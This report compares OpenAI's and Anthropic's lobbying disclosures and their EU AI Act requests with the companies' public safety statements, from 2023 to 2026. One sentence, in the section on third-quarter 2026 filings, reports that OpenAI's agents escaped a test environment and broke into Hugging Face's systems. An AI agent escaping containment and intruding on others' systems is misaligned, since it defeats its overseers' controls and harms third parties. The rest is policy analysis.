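# Lobbying by frontier AI companies compared with their public positions on safety

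## What lobbying records show and how to compare them with public statements

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The two that matter most for this subject are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021. Their competitors include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Executives at several of these companies have said in public that AI could do catastrophic harm and that governments should regulate it. The same companies employ lobbyists, write to legislators and pay for political campaigns while those legislators draft the regulation. Critics suspect that the public appeals cover for private efforts to weaken the rules, or that the companies want rules only large firms can afford. The companies reply that one can want regulation and still object to a particular bill.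 Both claims can be checked against documents, but these vary greatly in how much they disclose about what a company asked for. The best-known, the US federal lobbying report, discloses rather little.

### The public baseline

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. When a senator asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself onto outside computers. He said he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. Licensing is about the strictest tool a regulator has, because developers need permission in advance. By May 2025 Altman had come to oppose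 requiring government approval before release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI systems could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and models, fund research on measuring what AI systems can do, and set up a testing and auditing regime. New models would have to pass safety tests, some run by outside auditors and government security experts, before the public could use them. A compulsory test that can stop a release would have much the same effect as the licence Altman proposed.

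Both men were asking for binding duties that applied before release, but the companies adopted voluntary commitments. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised the White House, among other things, to test their models' security before release. Anthropic then published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in 2025. These are safety and security protocols, written plans for testing models for catastrophic risks and limiting those risks. A company can rewrite its protocol whenever it likes. A law that requires only what the protocol already contains adds little new work, but it takes away the company's freedom to stop.

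### What counts as lobbying in Washington

Neither man's testimony counted as lobbying under US law. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, whose text appears on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, regulation, programmes, contracts or nominations. It lists nineteen exceptions, including testimony to a congressional committee; speeches, articles and other material distributed to the public; comments on the record in a public proceeding; answers to a call for comments in the Federal Register; and written replies to an official who has asked for specific information. Most of what a company says openly about AI policy therefore falls outside the Act, which was designed to expose what companies say to officials in private.

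A contact also counts as lobbying only if it is with a covered official. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, the Executive Office of the President, senior political appointees and the highest military ranks. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued jointly by the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, who receive the filings, excludes career senior executives unless they also hold one of the listed positions. A company that tries to persuade a career scientist at the Commerce Department has ordinarily made no lobbying contact.

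A person is a "lobbyist" for a client if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. "Lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts and the research, planning and coordination behind them. They can also include a communication that the Act exempts from being a contact, if it supports one that is not exempt. An organisation that employs a lobbyist must register once its lobbying expenses exceed, or it expects them to exceed, $16,000 in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from the client. Registration is due within 45 days.

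Chief executives rarely reach the 20 percent mark. The guidance gives the example of a defence contractor whose chief executive flies to Washington to discuss a contract. The company must count the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary in its expenses, but it does not list the executive as a lobbyist. A private meeting between Altman or Amodei and a senator would likewise appear only as a small addition to the company's reported lobbying expenses.

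A registered organisation files an LD-2 report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report gives a good-faith estimate of the organisation's lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The organisation also picks issue codes from a fixed list, such as "CPI" for the computer industry and "DEF" for defence. Under each code, it lists the specific issues, the houses of Congress and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names.

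Two filings show how much the level of detail can vary. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, gives a single sum of $890,000, four lobbyists and a few topic words (artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy), but no bills. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, lists twelve bills by number, along with the annual defence authorisation and the federal budget, most of them followed by a phrase such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence".

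The guidance requires filers to give bill numbers when they lobby on a bill, and to describe the issue well enough for a member of the public to understand it from the report alone. OpenAI's entry seems to fall short of that standard, though its lobbyists may not have discussed a particular bill that quarter, and the form doesn't show whether they did. The guidance lacks the force of law, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

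### What an LD-2 report leaves out

The largest omission from lobbying records is whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Anthropic's entry for S.3062, the GUARD Act, a bill on children's use of chatbots, would read the same whether the company was lobbying for the bill or against it. The law does not require companies to state their position, so a company that leaves it out is not hiding anything it had to disclose.

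The report also doesn't divide the money by subject. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026 under three issue codes, with nearly the same list of subjects under each. Nobody outside the company can work out how much went on AI safety legislation and how much on chip exports or defence procurement. This limits any tally of "AI lobbying". Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026), for example, analysed five years of data by finding the instances in which a lobbyist reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. That method can measure how many lobbyists worked on these subjects, but not what they wanted.

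The topics listed in lobbying filings also change little in response to events. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), the government delayed the rollout of OpenAI's latest model and the company spent a record amount on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The topics Axios reported from OpenAI's filing for that quarter were copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, all of which the company had listed half a year earlier.

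State lobbying and appeals to the public, known as grassroots lobbying, also mostly fall outside the total. In the guidance's example, a corporation that wants a bypass built around a city hires one firm to help write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The corporation counts the cost of the plan but not the cost of the advertising space. However, the Act lets companies choose an accounting method. Under "Method A" they use the Act's own definitions, which exclude state and grassroots lobbying. Under the other methods they use tax-law definitions, which include both, and they may not subtract them. Anthropic used Method A in the first quarter of 2026. Two companies' totals are comparable only if both chose the same method.

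A company must include what it pays outside lobbying firms in its own total, and each firm also files separately, so adding the filings together counts that money twice. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, listed OpenAI's $1.02 million for the first quarter of 2026 alongside $330,000 in payments to four outside firms. If OpenAI followed the filing guidance, the $1.02 million already includes the $330,000. The portion of trade association dues that an association spends on lobbying also belongs in the member's total. But the association's positions appear under its own name, and a member is generally listed as an affiliate only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in directing the lobbying.

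Lobbying reports also exclude election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a political group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. That gift is many times the company's quarterly lobbying expenses.

The filings seem fairly dependable within these limits. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, samples them every year, and its *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) estimated that 97 percent of newly registered lobbyists filed the quarterly report they owed. An LD-2 report is good evidence that a company lobbied, whom it lobbied and roughly what it spent, but finding out what the company wanted requires other sources.

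### Records that disclose the request

| Record | Money | Subject | Side taken | Change requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-2 report | One total per quarter | Topics, sometimes bills | No | No |
| California lobbying report | Totals per quarter | Bills by number | No | No |
| EU Transparency Register | Annual range | Legislative files | No | Rarely |
| Position letter | No | One bill | Yes | Usually |
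| Freedom-of-information release | Rarely | Varies | Often | Often, sometimes in the company's own words |

In California, companies that employ or hire lobbyists report quarterly to the Secretary of State. These reports are more precise than many federal ones because they list the bills on which a company lobbied, but the company does not have to say whether it supported or opposed them. Campaign committees file separate forms. In January, OpenAI submitted one for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose registered name lists OpenAI as a sponsor (OpenAI, 2026). The form identifies OpenAI's corporate owner and contains nothing about policy.

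The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU institutions. A 2021 agreement made registration a precondition for certain kinds of lobbying (European Union, 2021). Lobbying here means any activity meant to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions. Exceptions include advice to clients on compliance, replies to direct requests for factual information, and spontaneous encounters (Secretariat of the Transparency Register, 2025).

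When the European Parliament approved the agreement, its members regretted that it covered only the institutions' most senior staff, according to the procedure file on Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work. The Commission has since extended its own rules on publishing meetings to lower-ranking managers. Entries in such registers still tend to be general. OpenAI's 2024 entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* ("Competitive implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany"), gives its aim as establishing innovative and competitive AI regulation, an aim that almost any change to the law could serve.

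Position letters are far more useful. In California an organisation can tell a committee that it supports a bill, opposes it, or will "support if amended", meaning that it will back the bill only if the legislature makes changes that the letter must specify. A reader can then compare those changes with the bill. However, the organisation knows that others may read its letter, and it may say something different in a phone call to the governor's office.

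Freedom-of-information releases come closest to showing what companies tell officials in private. Practice Source's *Time Magazine Exclusive* reproduces the opening of a 2023 investigation for which TIME obtained documents from the European Commission. It reports that while Altman toured world capitals calling for global AI regulation, OpenAI was asking EU officials to change the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in ways that would lighten its own burden. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* describes one request, that the law not treat OpenAI's general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties. Other releases reveal less. The Currency (2025) used Irish documents to establish that OpenAI's representatives met enterprise department officials at a dinner in Galway in September 2024 and formally in October, weeks before a general election. They wanted to promote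 the company's technology and learn how Ireland would enforce the AI Act.

This evidence is uneven because documents are released only when a journalist or campaigner requests them, and the US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress. The public therefore knows more about what OpenAI asked EU officials for in 2022 than about what any of these companies has asked a senator's staff for. A company with no embarrassing releases may just not have been investigated.

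### Constraining, relieving and entrenching rules

The next step is to classify each known request by its effect on the company that made it. A constraining rule makes the company do something it would not otherwise do, or exposes it to penalties or liability it would not otherwise face. A relieving rule removes or lowers a duty, penalty or liability that the company faces or would face. An entrenching rule burdens the company less than it burdens its present or future rivals.

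A rule can be both constraining and entrenching, and Altman's proposed licensing agency is the standard example. It would have constrained OpenAI by requiring a new licence that the company could lose. It may also have been entrenching. As an invented example, if compliance cost $20 million a year regardless of a developer's size, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue and half from a challenger with $40 million. Sparing start-ups, as Altman suggested, answers part of this objection, since a high enough threshold would exempt small firms. But a challenger that had just grown past the threshold would still face the full cost.

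A liability shield can be both relieving and entrenching. It is relieving because it protects a developer from lawsuits over specified harms if the developer meets stated conditions. It is also entrenching if the condition is a published safety protocol of the kind the largest developers already have, because rivals without one can still be sued. A federal law may both require safety tests and pre-empt (override) stricter state laws. Such a law constrains developers where no state had acted and relieves them where a state had stricter rules.

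"Entrenching" describes how a rule's costs are distributed, and someone who proposes such a rule may sincerely believe in it. The company proposing it also need not be the larger party. In September 2025, OpenAI urged the EU's competition chief to act against practices by which dominant platforms, particularly Google, could lock in their users, according to Tech Digest's account of a Bloomberg report on the meeting notes. Such action would cost Google more than OpenAI, so it meets the definition even though OpenAI presented itself as the newcomer.

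### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to each bill and each company.

1. What was the company saying in public at the time? A letter from 2026 belongs beside statements from 2026. The testimony of 2023 shows how far a position has moved, which is a separate matter from whether the company was saying one thing and asking for another.

2. What did it ask for? A letter or a proposed amendment is the best evidence, then officials' notes of a meeting, then press accounts that rely on unnamed people. An LD-2 entry alone leaves this question open.

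3. Would the request have strengthened or weakened the text on the table? The comparison is with the bill as it stood when the request arrived. A company can ask for a bill to be cut down, endorse what remains, and truthfully say that it supported regulation. Measured against having no law, it backed a constraining rule; measured against the earlier draft, it sought relief. Both facts belong in the account.

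4. Did the request go beyond what the company already did voluntarily? Support for a law that copies the company's own protocol is cheap, though not worthless, since the law would bind competitors and prevent the company from backing out. Support for outside audits, penalties, or pre-harm enforcement (the power to penalise inadequate precautions before anyone has suffered harm) costs more and so says more about the company's intentions.

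5. What became law? The outcome shows whether the request mattered, but it rarely shows whose request it was. Digital Watch reports that amendments OpenAI had proposed appeared in the text of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. It also notes that Microsoft and Google had already argued for the same treatment of general-purpose systems.

A gap between a company's public statements and its private lobbying is not, by itself, evidence of bad faith. A chief executive who wanted licensing in 2023 may have concluded by 2025 that it would do more harm than good. If so, the public statements should change at about the same time as the lobbying, and this explanation is less plausible if the company lobbies against an idea for a year while its executives keep praising it. A bill may also be badly drafted, with definitions that cover the wrong developers or duties that nobody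 can meet. A company that objects only to the drafting can usually suggest better wording that keeps the duty, while one that opposes the duty itself will suggest wording that removes it.

A preference for federal law is the hardest of these explanations to judge. Complying with fifty state regimes would be a real burden, and AI models cross state lines. But a company can sincerely prefer federal law and still benefit from the years in which Congress passes nothing. Readers can check whether the company supports a specific federal bill with duties comparable to those in the state laws it wants to override, or only asks Congress to override them.

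## Federal lobbying filings of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

Both companies began lobbying Washington in 2023, the year Altman and Amodei testified. OpenAI reported $260,000 in its first quarterly filing. In the third quarter of 2026, the two companies together reported $3.64 million, and Anthropic had become the larger spender. The filings are good evidence of that growth but much weaker evidence of how much effort went into safety rules. Several of the totals in circulation also count some of the money twice.

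### Reported spending

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 (fourth quarter only) | $210,000 to $280,000, probably all through outside firms |
| 2024 | $1.76m | $720,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | about $1.7m together with Q4 |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | $1.01m |
| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | see Q2 |
| All of 2025 | $2.99m | about $3.1m |
| Q1 2026 | $1.02m | $1.56m |
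| Q2 2026 | $1.20m | $1.97m |
| Q3 2026 | $1.53m | $2.11m |

From 2024 onward, the figures are the companies' own totals and exclude the separate reports of the firms they hire. Most of OpenAI's quarterly figures up to 2025 come from Ithildin, a little-known website that compiles public records. Its figure for the first quarter of 2025 matches the one in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and its figure for the third matches the one on Legis1, a site that tracks Congress. The nine quarterly figures, including the $890,000 in OpenAI's own report for the fourth quarter, add up to the $5.01 million that Ithildin gives. Anthropic's 2024 figure comes from PowerMap (2026), another unofficial site. PowerMap's OpenAI total for that year matches the sum of the four quarterly figures.

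Accounts of when Anthropic started lobbying also differ. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic first registered that year and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) dates its first lobbying to March 2024. Both can be right, because Anthropic's registration as an employer of its own lobbyists took effect on 19 March 2024, and the 2023 money presumably went to outside firms, which register separately for each client. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts the 2023 spending at $210,000, and PowerMap puts it at $280,000.

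Anthropic spent well under half as much as OpenAI on federal lobbying in 2024, about the same in 2025, and 50 percent more in the first nine months of 2026. Some of this growth has little to do with safety legislation. Early in 2026 Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. In June, according to Axios, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, its models went offline, and it rushed to negotiate. Both disputes gave Anthropic reason to lobby regardless of its views on AI regulation. But they can't explain the whole rise, because its spending had already passed $1 million a quarter in the autumn of 2025.

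### How the sums compare with larger companies and with revenue

| Company | 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $13.8m (first half) | $5.99m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62m | $3.57m or $5.3m |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | $2.69m |
| Anthropic | about $3.1m | $1.97m |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.25m |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | $1.20m |

Meta spent nearly twice as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined in the second quarter of 2026. The larger companies also lobby on tax, trade, competition and privacy, so their totals are even less informative about AI than those of the two specialist developers. The 2025 figures for Alphabet and Microsoft come from Raw Story's report on an Issue One analysis, Nvidia's from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Meta's from PowerMap.

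Axios puts Alphabet's lobbying spending at $3.57 million and Issue One puts it at $5.3 million for the same quarter, probably because Google files under several names. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* combines Google LLC, Google Client Services LLC and Google Cloud into one total, and also combines two OpenAI entities. Searching for only one of these names gives too low a total.

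These sums are very small for companies of this size. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report in The Information summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI spent $3.7 billion in 1st quarter of 2026* (2026). It spent about 0.018 percent of that revenue on lobbying. The $2.99 million it spent on lobbying in 2025 was less than 0.01 percent of its total spending that year, which the Financial Times reported as roughly $34 billion. OpenAI could easily afford to match Meta's lobbying budget, so its own budget probably reflects how many lobbyists it thinks it can use.

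The number of lobbyists depends on who is counted. Anthropic listed seven in each of its first two reports of 2026, and OpenAI listed four at the end of 2025. These numbers leave out lobbyists at outside firms, because federal guidance tells companies to name only their own employees. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted three lobbyists for OpenAI in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Issue One counted 324 across Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Thirty-one of the 324 worked at firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

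Many of these lobbyists used to work for the officials they now lobby. OpenAI's four lobbyists include a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee and a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham, according to Legis1. Three of Anthropic's seven lobbyists were new at the start of 2026, including one who had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate and another who had left a congressman's office that January.

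The two companies' lobbying is part of a wider increase in lobbying on AI. Public Citizen found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The share was 11 percent in 2020.

### Totals that count the same money twice

The total a company reports on its LD-2 should include the fees it pays to outside firms, "even if it seems like double counting", according to Political Law Briefing's *Reporting the amount spent on the LD-2* (2014). Several published totals count those fees twice.

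Legis1 seems to have counted OpenAI's payments to outside lobbying firms twice. It gave the company's total up to the third quarter of 2025 as $5.33 million, while OpenAI's own reports to that point add up to $4.12 million. Adding the $600,000 and $590,000 that Legis1 lists for the law firms DLA Piper and Akin Gump gives $5.31 million, almost exactly the Legis1 figure. Ithildin likewise gives a total of $6.95 million for 2023 to 2025 by adding the income of three outside firms to $5.01 million, which it calls "in-house" spending. That label is misleading if OpenAI followed the guidance, because the $5.01 million should already include payments to outside firms.

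The Financial Times figures are harder to untangle. In July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had spent $380,000 in 2023 and $1.8 million in the first half of 2025. A year later it reported $2.22 million for the first half of 2026 and, as Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) relayed, described this as almost double the year before. The two reports conflict, since $2.22 million is only 23 percent more than $1.8 million. It is 88 percent more than $1.18 million, which is what OpenAI's own reports give for the first half of 2025. The 2026 comparison therefore used the company's reports and the 2025 article used something else. (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives the comparison year as 2022, which must be a slip, because OpenAI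 had no federal lobbyists then.)

Outside fees probably explain the 2023 discrepancy. OpenAI reported $260,000, leaving $120,000 to account for, and Bloomberg Law reported that DLA Piper started lobbying for OpenAI that October and Akin Gump on 21 November. Fees could also explain the extra $620,000 in the first half of 2025, though they would have to be well above the two firms' average. Another possibility is that OpenAI's $620,000 filing for the second quarter of 2025 was counted twice, which would also produce $1.8 million. Either way, $1.18 million is the better figure for that half-year.

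A larger discrepancy appeared in October 2026, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million, as Infobae (2026) pointed out. Infobae attributed the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia used a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two used the definition in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. The methods can't explain the difference, because they affect only the amounts the companies report, and those amounts add up to $5.79 million.

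Outside fees fit the evidence better. POGO reported a 23 percent rise in spending since the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. The companies' own reports for the second quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO's total was about $1.7 million too high in both quarters, and regular retainers to lobbying firms would produce a steady excess like this.

The Nvidia figures support the same conclusion. Infobae puts the company's lobbying spending at $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia reported $1.25 million for the second quarter and $2.15 million for the third, so its own reports would add up to Infobae's total only if it had spent $2.64 million in the first. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, the third quarter was the first in which Nvidia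 spent more than $2 million. The $6.04 million must therefore include spending that is not in Nvidia's own reports. It is less certain that fees to outside firms are large enough to explain the gap. OpenAI paid such firms $330,000 in the first quarter, about a fifth of the gap, so Nvidia and Anthropic would have to account for most of the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic used the same accounting method in the third quarter of 2026, so a reader can compare their figures. Nvidia used a different method, which includes state and grassroots lobbying but covers a much narrower group of executive-branch officials, according to *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010), a law-firm newsletter. Nvidia's figure could be higher or lower than it would have been under the other method.

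The Washington Examiner's figures for Anthropic look inflated too. The newspaper reports $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025, while Legis1 gives $1.01 million, based on the company's own report. The Examiner's total since 2023, just over $5.1 million, is roughly $1 million more than the sum of the annual figures in the table. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* also records $240,000 from the company to one outside firm, Aquia Group, over four filings in this period.

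Bloomberg Government's tally, by contrast, understates spending because it counts only what outside firms earned, almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and leaves out companies' own reports. By this measure, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers spent more than Anthropic, which relied mainly on its own staff.

### Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026

Anthropic filed this report on 20 July 2026 under seven issue codes: computers, science and technology, defence, health, consumer issues, energy and labour. The lists under computers and science are identical, and the defence list repeats 18 of the same entries, so only 25 of the form's 76 entries are distinct. The count below groups these 25 by their wording.

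| Subject | Items | Share | What Anthropic listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and copying of models | 6 | 24% | Two general lines on export controls and distillation; the AI Diffusion Rule; the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts |
| Defence, intelligence and procurement | 5 | 20% | Procurement and acceptable use; the defence and intelligence authorisation bills; two bills on military AI |
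| General AI regulation and security | 5 | 20% | Legislation and standards; oversight; reliability and cybersecurity; two bills on infrastructure threats and national security safeguards |
| Jobs and the economy | 4 | 16% | One general line; three bills on job effects, workforce transparency and an economic commission |
| Child safety | 2 | 8% | The GUARD and KIDS Acts |
| Energy | 2 | 8% | Energy infrastructure; funding for the Energy Department's Genesis Mission |
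| Health care | 1 | 4% | One general line |
| Copyright | 0 | 0% | Nothing |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities cheaply.

None of the 25 items mentions catastrophic risk, biological weapons, loss of control or testing before release. The 20 percent of items in the general category could concern catastrophic risk, so its share of the list is between zero and 20 percent. Counting all 76 entries instead of the 25 distinct ones gives the same upper figure. Anthropic's report for the previous quarter was shorter, with 16 items and only three numbered bills, and 3 of the 16 items (19 percent) belong in the general category.

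The result depends heavily on whether chip controls count as safety policy. In 2023 testimony about catastrophic risk, Amodei asked Congress to secure the chip supply chain. Adding the six items on chips and distillation raises the upper limit to 11 of 25, or 44 percent. The same controls also hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors, so a sceptic would classify them as commercial, and the list doesn't show which classification is right.

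No item on Anthropic's 2026 list names the compulsory testing and auditing regime that Amodei also requested in 2023. The list includes the GUARD Act and three bills on employment but omits the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which was before the same Congress. Legis1, writing about Anthropic's lobbying in late 2025, described that act as a bill to create AI safety standards, in line with the company's core mission. Filers are supposed to give the number of any bill they lobby on, so Anthropic's lobbyists probably didn't press for it between April and June. They may have thought it had no chance of passing.

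A count like this gives every item the same weight. The defence authorisation bill and health care each count as one item, and a single phone call is listed the same way as a three-month campaign. The line on "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" could cover most of the quarter's work or almost none of it. The number of lobbyists assigned to each issue is a rough second measure, though it doesn't show how they divided their time. Anthropic assigned all seven to computers, science and defence, five to labour, three each to health and energy, and two to consumer issues, which include the child-safety bills.

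In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Congress and the White House. In the second, when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models, they also contacted Commerce and the Treasury. The filings for both quarters list Defense Department procurement rules as a subject but don't list the department among the bodies contacted. Contacts with career officials and contracting staff generally don't count as lobbying under the Act, and neither do court proceedings, so much of the dispute with the Pentagon may not have required disclosure.

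### OpenAI's report for the fourth quarter of 2025

OpenAI's form is much shorter. Under computers, it lists artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and copyright. Under copyright, it lists artificial intelligence and copyright. Under science, it repeats the computer list with privacy in place of copyright. These ten entries cover five topics. Copyright accounts for two entries and has its own issue code. The form doesn't list chips, child safety or procurement, and it covers energy only if "infrastructure" is meant to include it.

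Calculating the share of these topics that concern catastrophic risk would not be useful, because two of them are too broad to classify. "Artificial intelligence" could include anything from licensing to school textbooks, and cybersecurity could mean protecting OpenAI's servers or testing whether its models can attack other people's. The share would be two in five if both topics counted and zero if neither did.

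The filing's vagueness matters because OpenAI had a specific public agenda by then. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for collaboration with the federal government. In December 2025, during the quarter this filing covers, President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. OpenAI had opposed state-level regulation, and its lobbyists contacted the White House that quarter, but the form doesn't show whether they discussed the order.

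The lobbying firms OpenAI hires have sometimes disclosed more than the company itself, and the bills they list can fill gaps in its own report. For example, ProPublica's lobbying database, using one outside firm's early filings for OpenAI, lists the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu.

### Changes in the third quarter of 2026

OpenAI's next well-documented filing covers July to September 2026. According to UA.News, it listed cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, mechanisms for overseeing AI safety, and antitrust protection for sharing information, along with copyright. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the State Department and the Small Business Administration as well as Congress, the White House and Commerce. Infobae linked the new cybersecurity agenda to an incident in July, when OpenAI's own agents escaped a test environment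 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI listed safety oversight by name in its filing for a quarter when it urgently needed to discuss the subject, whether to strengthen the rules or to soften them. Axios reported no such entry in the previous quarter's filing. If OpenAI was pressing Congress for safety rules before the summer of 2026, its lobbyists either reported that work under "artificial intelligence" or left it to executives and public statements.

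Anthropic's filing for the same quarter listed the AI provisions of the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Trump's order renaming AI "superintelligence". It also listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. If Anthropic was supporting that bill, it would be a notable concession, since AI companies depend on data centres and the bill could raise Anthropic's costs.

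Critics often infer companies' positions on regulation from how much they spend on lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was more careful, telling the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Steinhauser's claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic, the larger spender of the two developers, which Bloomberg Government quoted in February as wanting "flexible regulation". Kak's claim could be true of both companies, but testing it requires documents that state what a company wanted changed, and the most detailed of these come from Brussels.

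## OpenAI and the EU AI Act, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper with replacement wording for several parts of the AI Act. The European Commission later released it, so readers can compare OpenAI's requests with the successive drafts and the final law, which is rarely possible for a frontier developer. Most of the requests would have reduced OpenAI's regulatory burden. Legislators granted fewer of them than press coverage suggested, and they added duties the paper did not propose.

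### The high-risk category

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act regulates AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and leaves most others almost unrestricted. The high-risk category falls between these and covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, as well as AI for uses listed in an annex, such as selecting job applicants, deciding university admissions and judging whether someone can borrow money.

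OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) lists the main duties of a company that sells a high-risk system. The company must manage risks throughout the system's life, test for bias, write detailed technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and monitor the system afterwards. It must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements, and repeat it after any "substantial modification".

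General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly. OpenAI's GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could write a poem or screen job applications, and the 2021 proposal had no category for it. In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body that represents national governments), circulated a draft that set duties for providers of such systems. Providers were exempt if their instructions to customers excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

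The dispute was about which companies should carry the strictest duties. Microsoft and Google argued that it should be those that apply AI to a high-risk use, since only they know what the system is for. But a recruitment agency that rents a language model can't inspect or retrain it and is usually far smaller than the developer, so exempting developers could leave the duties with the firms least able to meet them.

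### What OpenAI asked for

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, which TIME drew on in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), OpenAI was worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and it asked how it could help. An unnamed Commission source told TIME that the employees never said what good regulation would look like. OpenAI's September paper, which went to Commission and Council officials, was much more specific.

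Its main request was to replace the clause on misuse. OpenAI argued that the clause rewarded ignorance, because a provider that studied how people might abuse its system would find reasons to expect misuse and lose the exemption, while a provider that never looked would keep it. OpenAI proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

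The incentive problem was real, but OpenAI's solution made no outsider responsible for checking the assessments. A provider could have known that customers were misusing its system and stayed exempt as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable". OpenAI also had an immediate stake in the change. The clause could easily have applied to OpenAI itself, since it told officials that it continually reviewed how people might misuse its systems.

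OpenAI's second request concerned a proposal that the European Parliament's lead negotiators made in April 2022. They wanted to class as high-risk any system that produced text a reader could mistake for a person's writing, or convincing fake audio or video of real people. OpenAI objected that this would make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E high-risk regardless of how anyone used them. It suggested relying instead on Article 52 of the draft, which required disclosure of AI-generated content.

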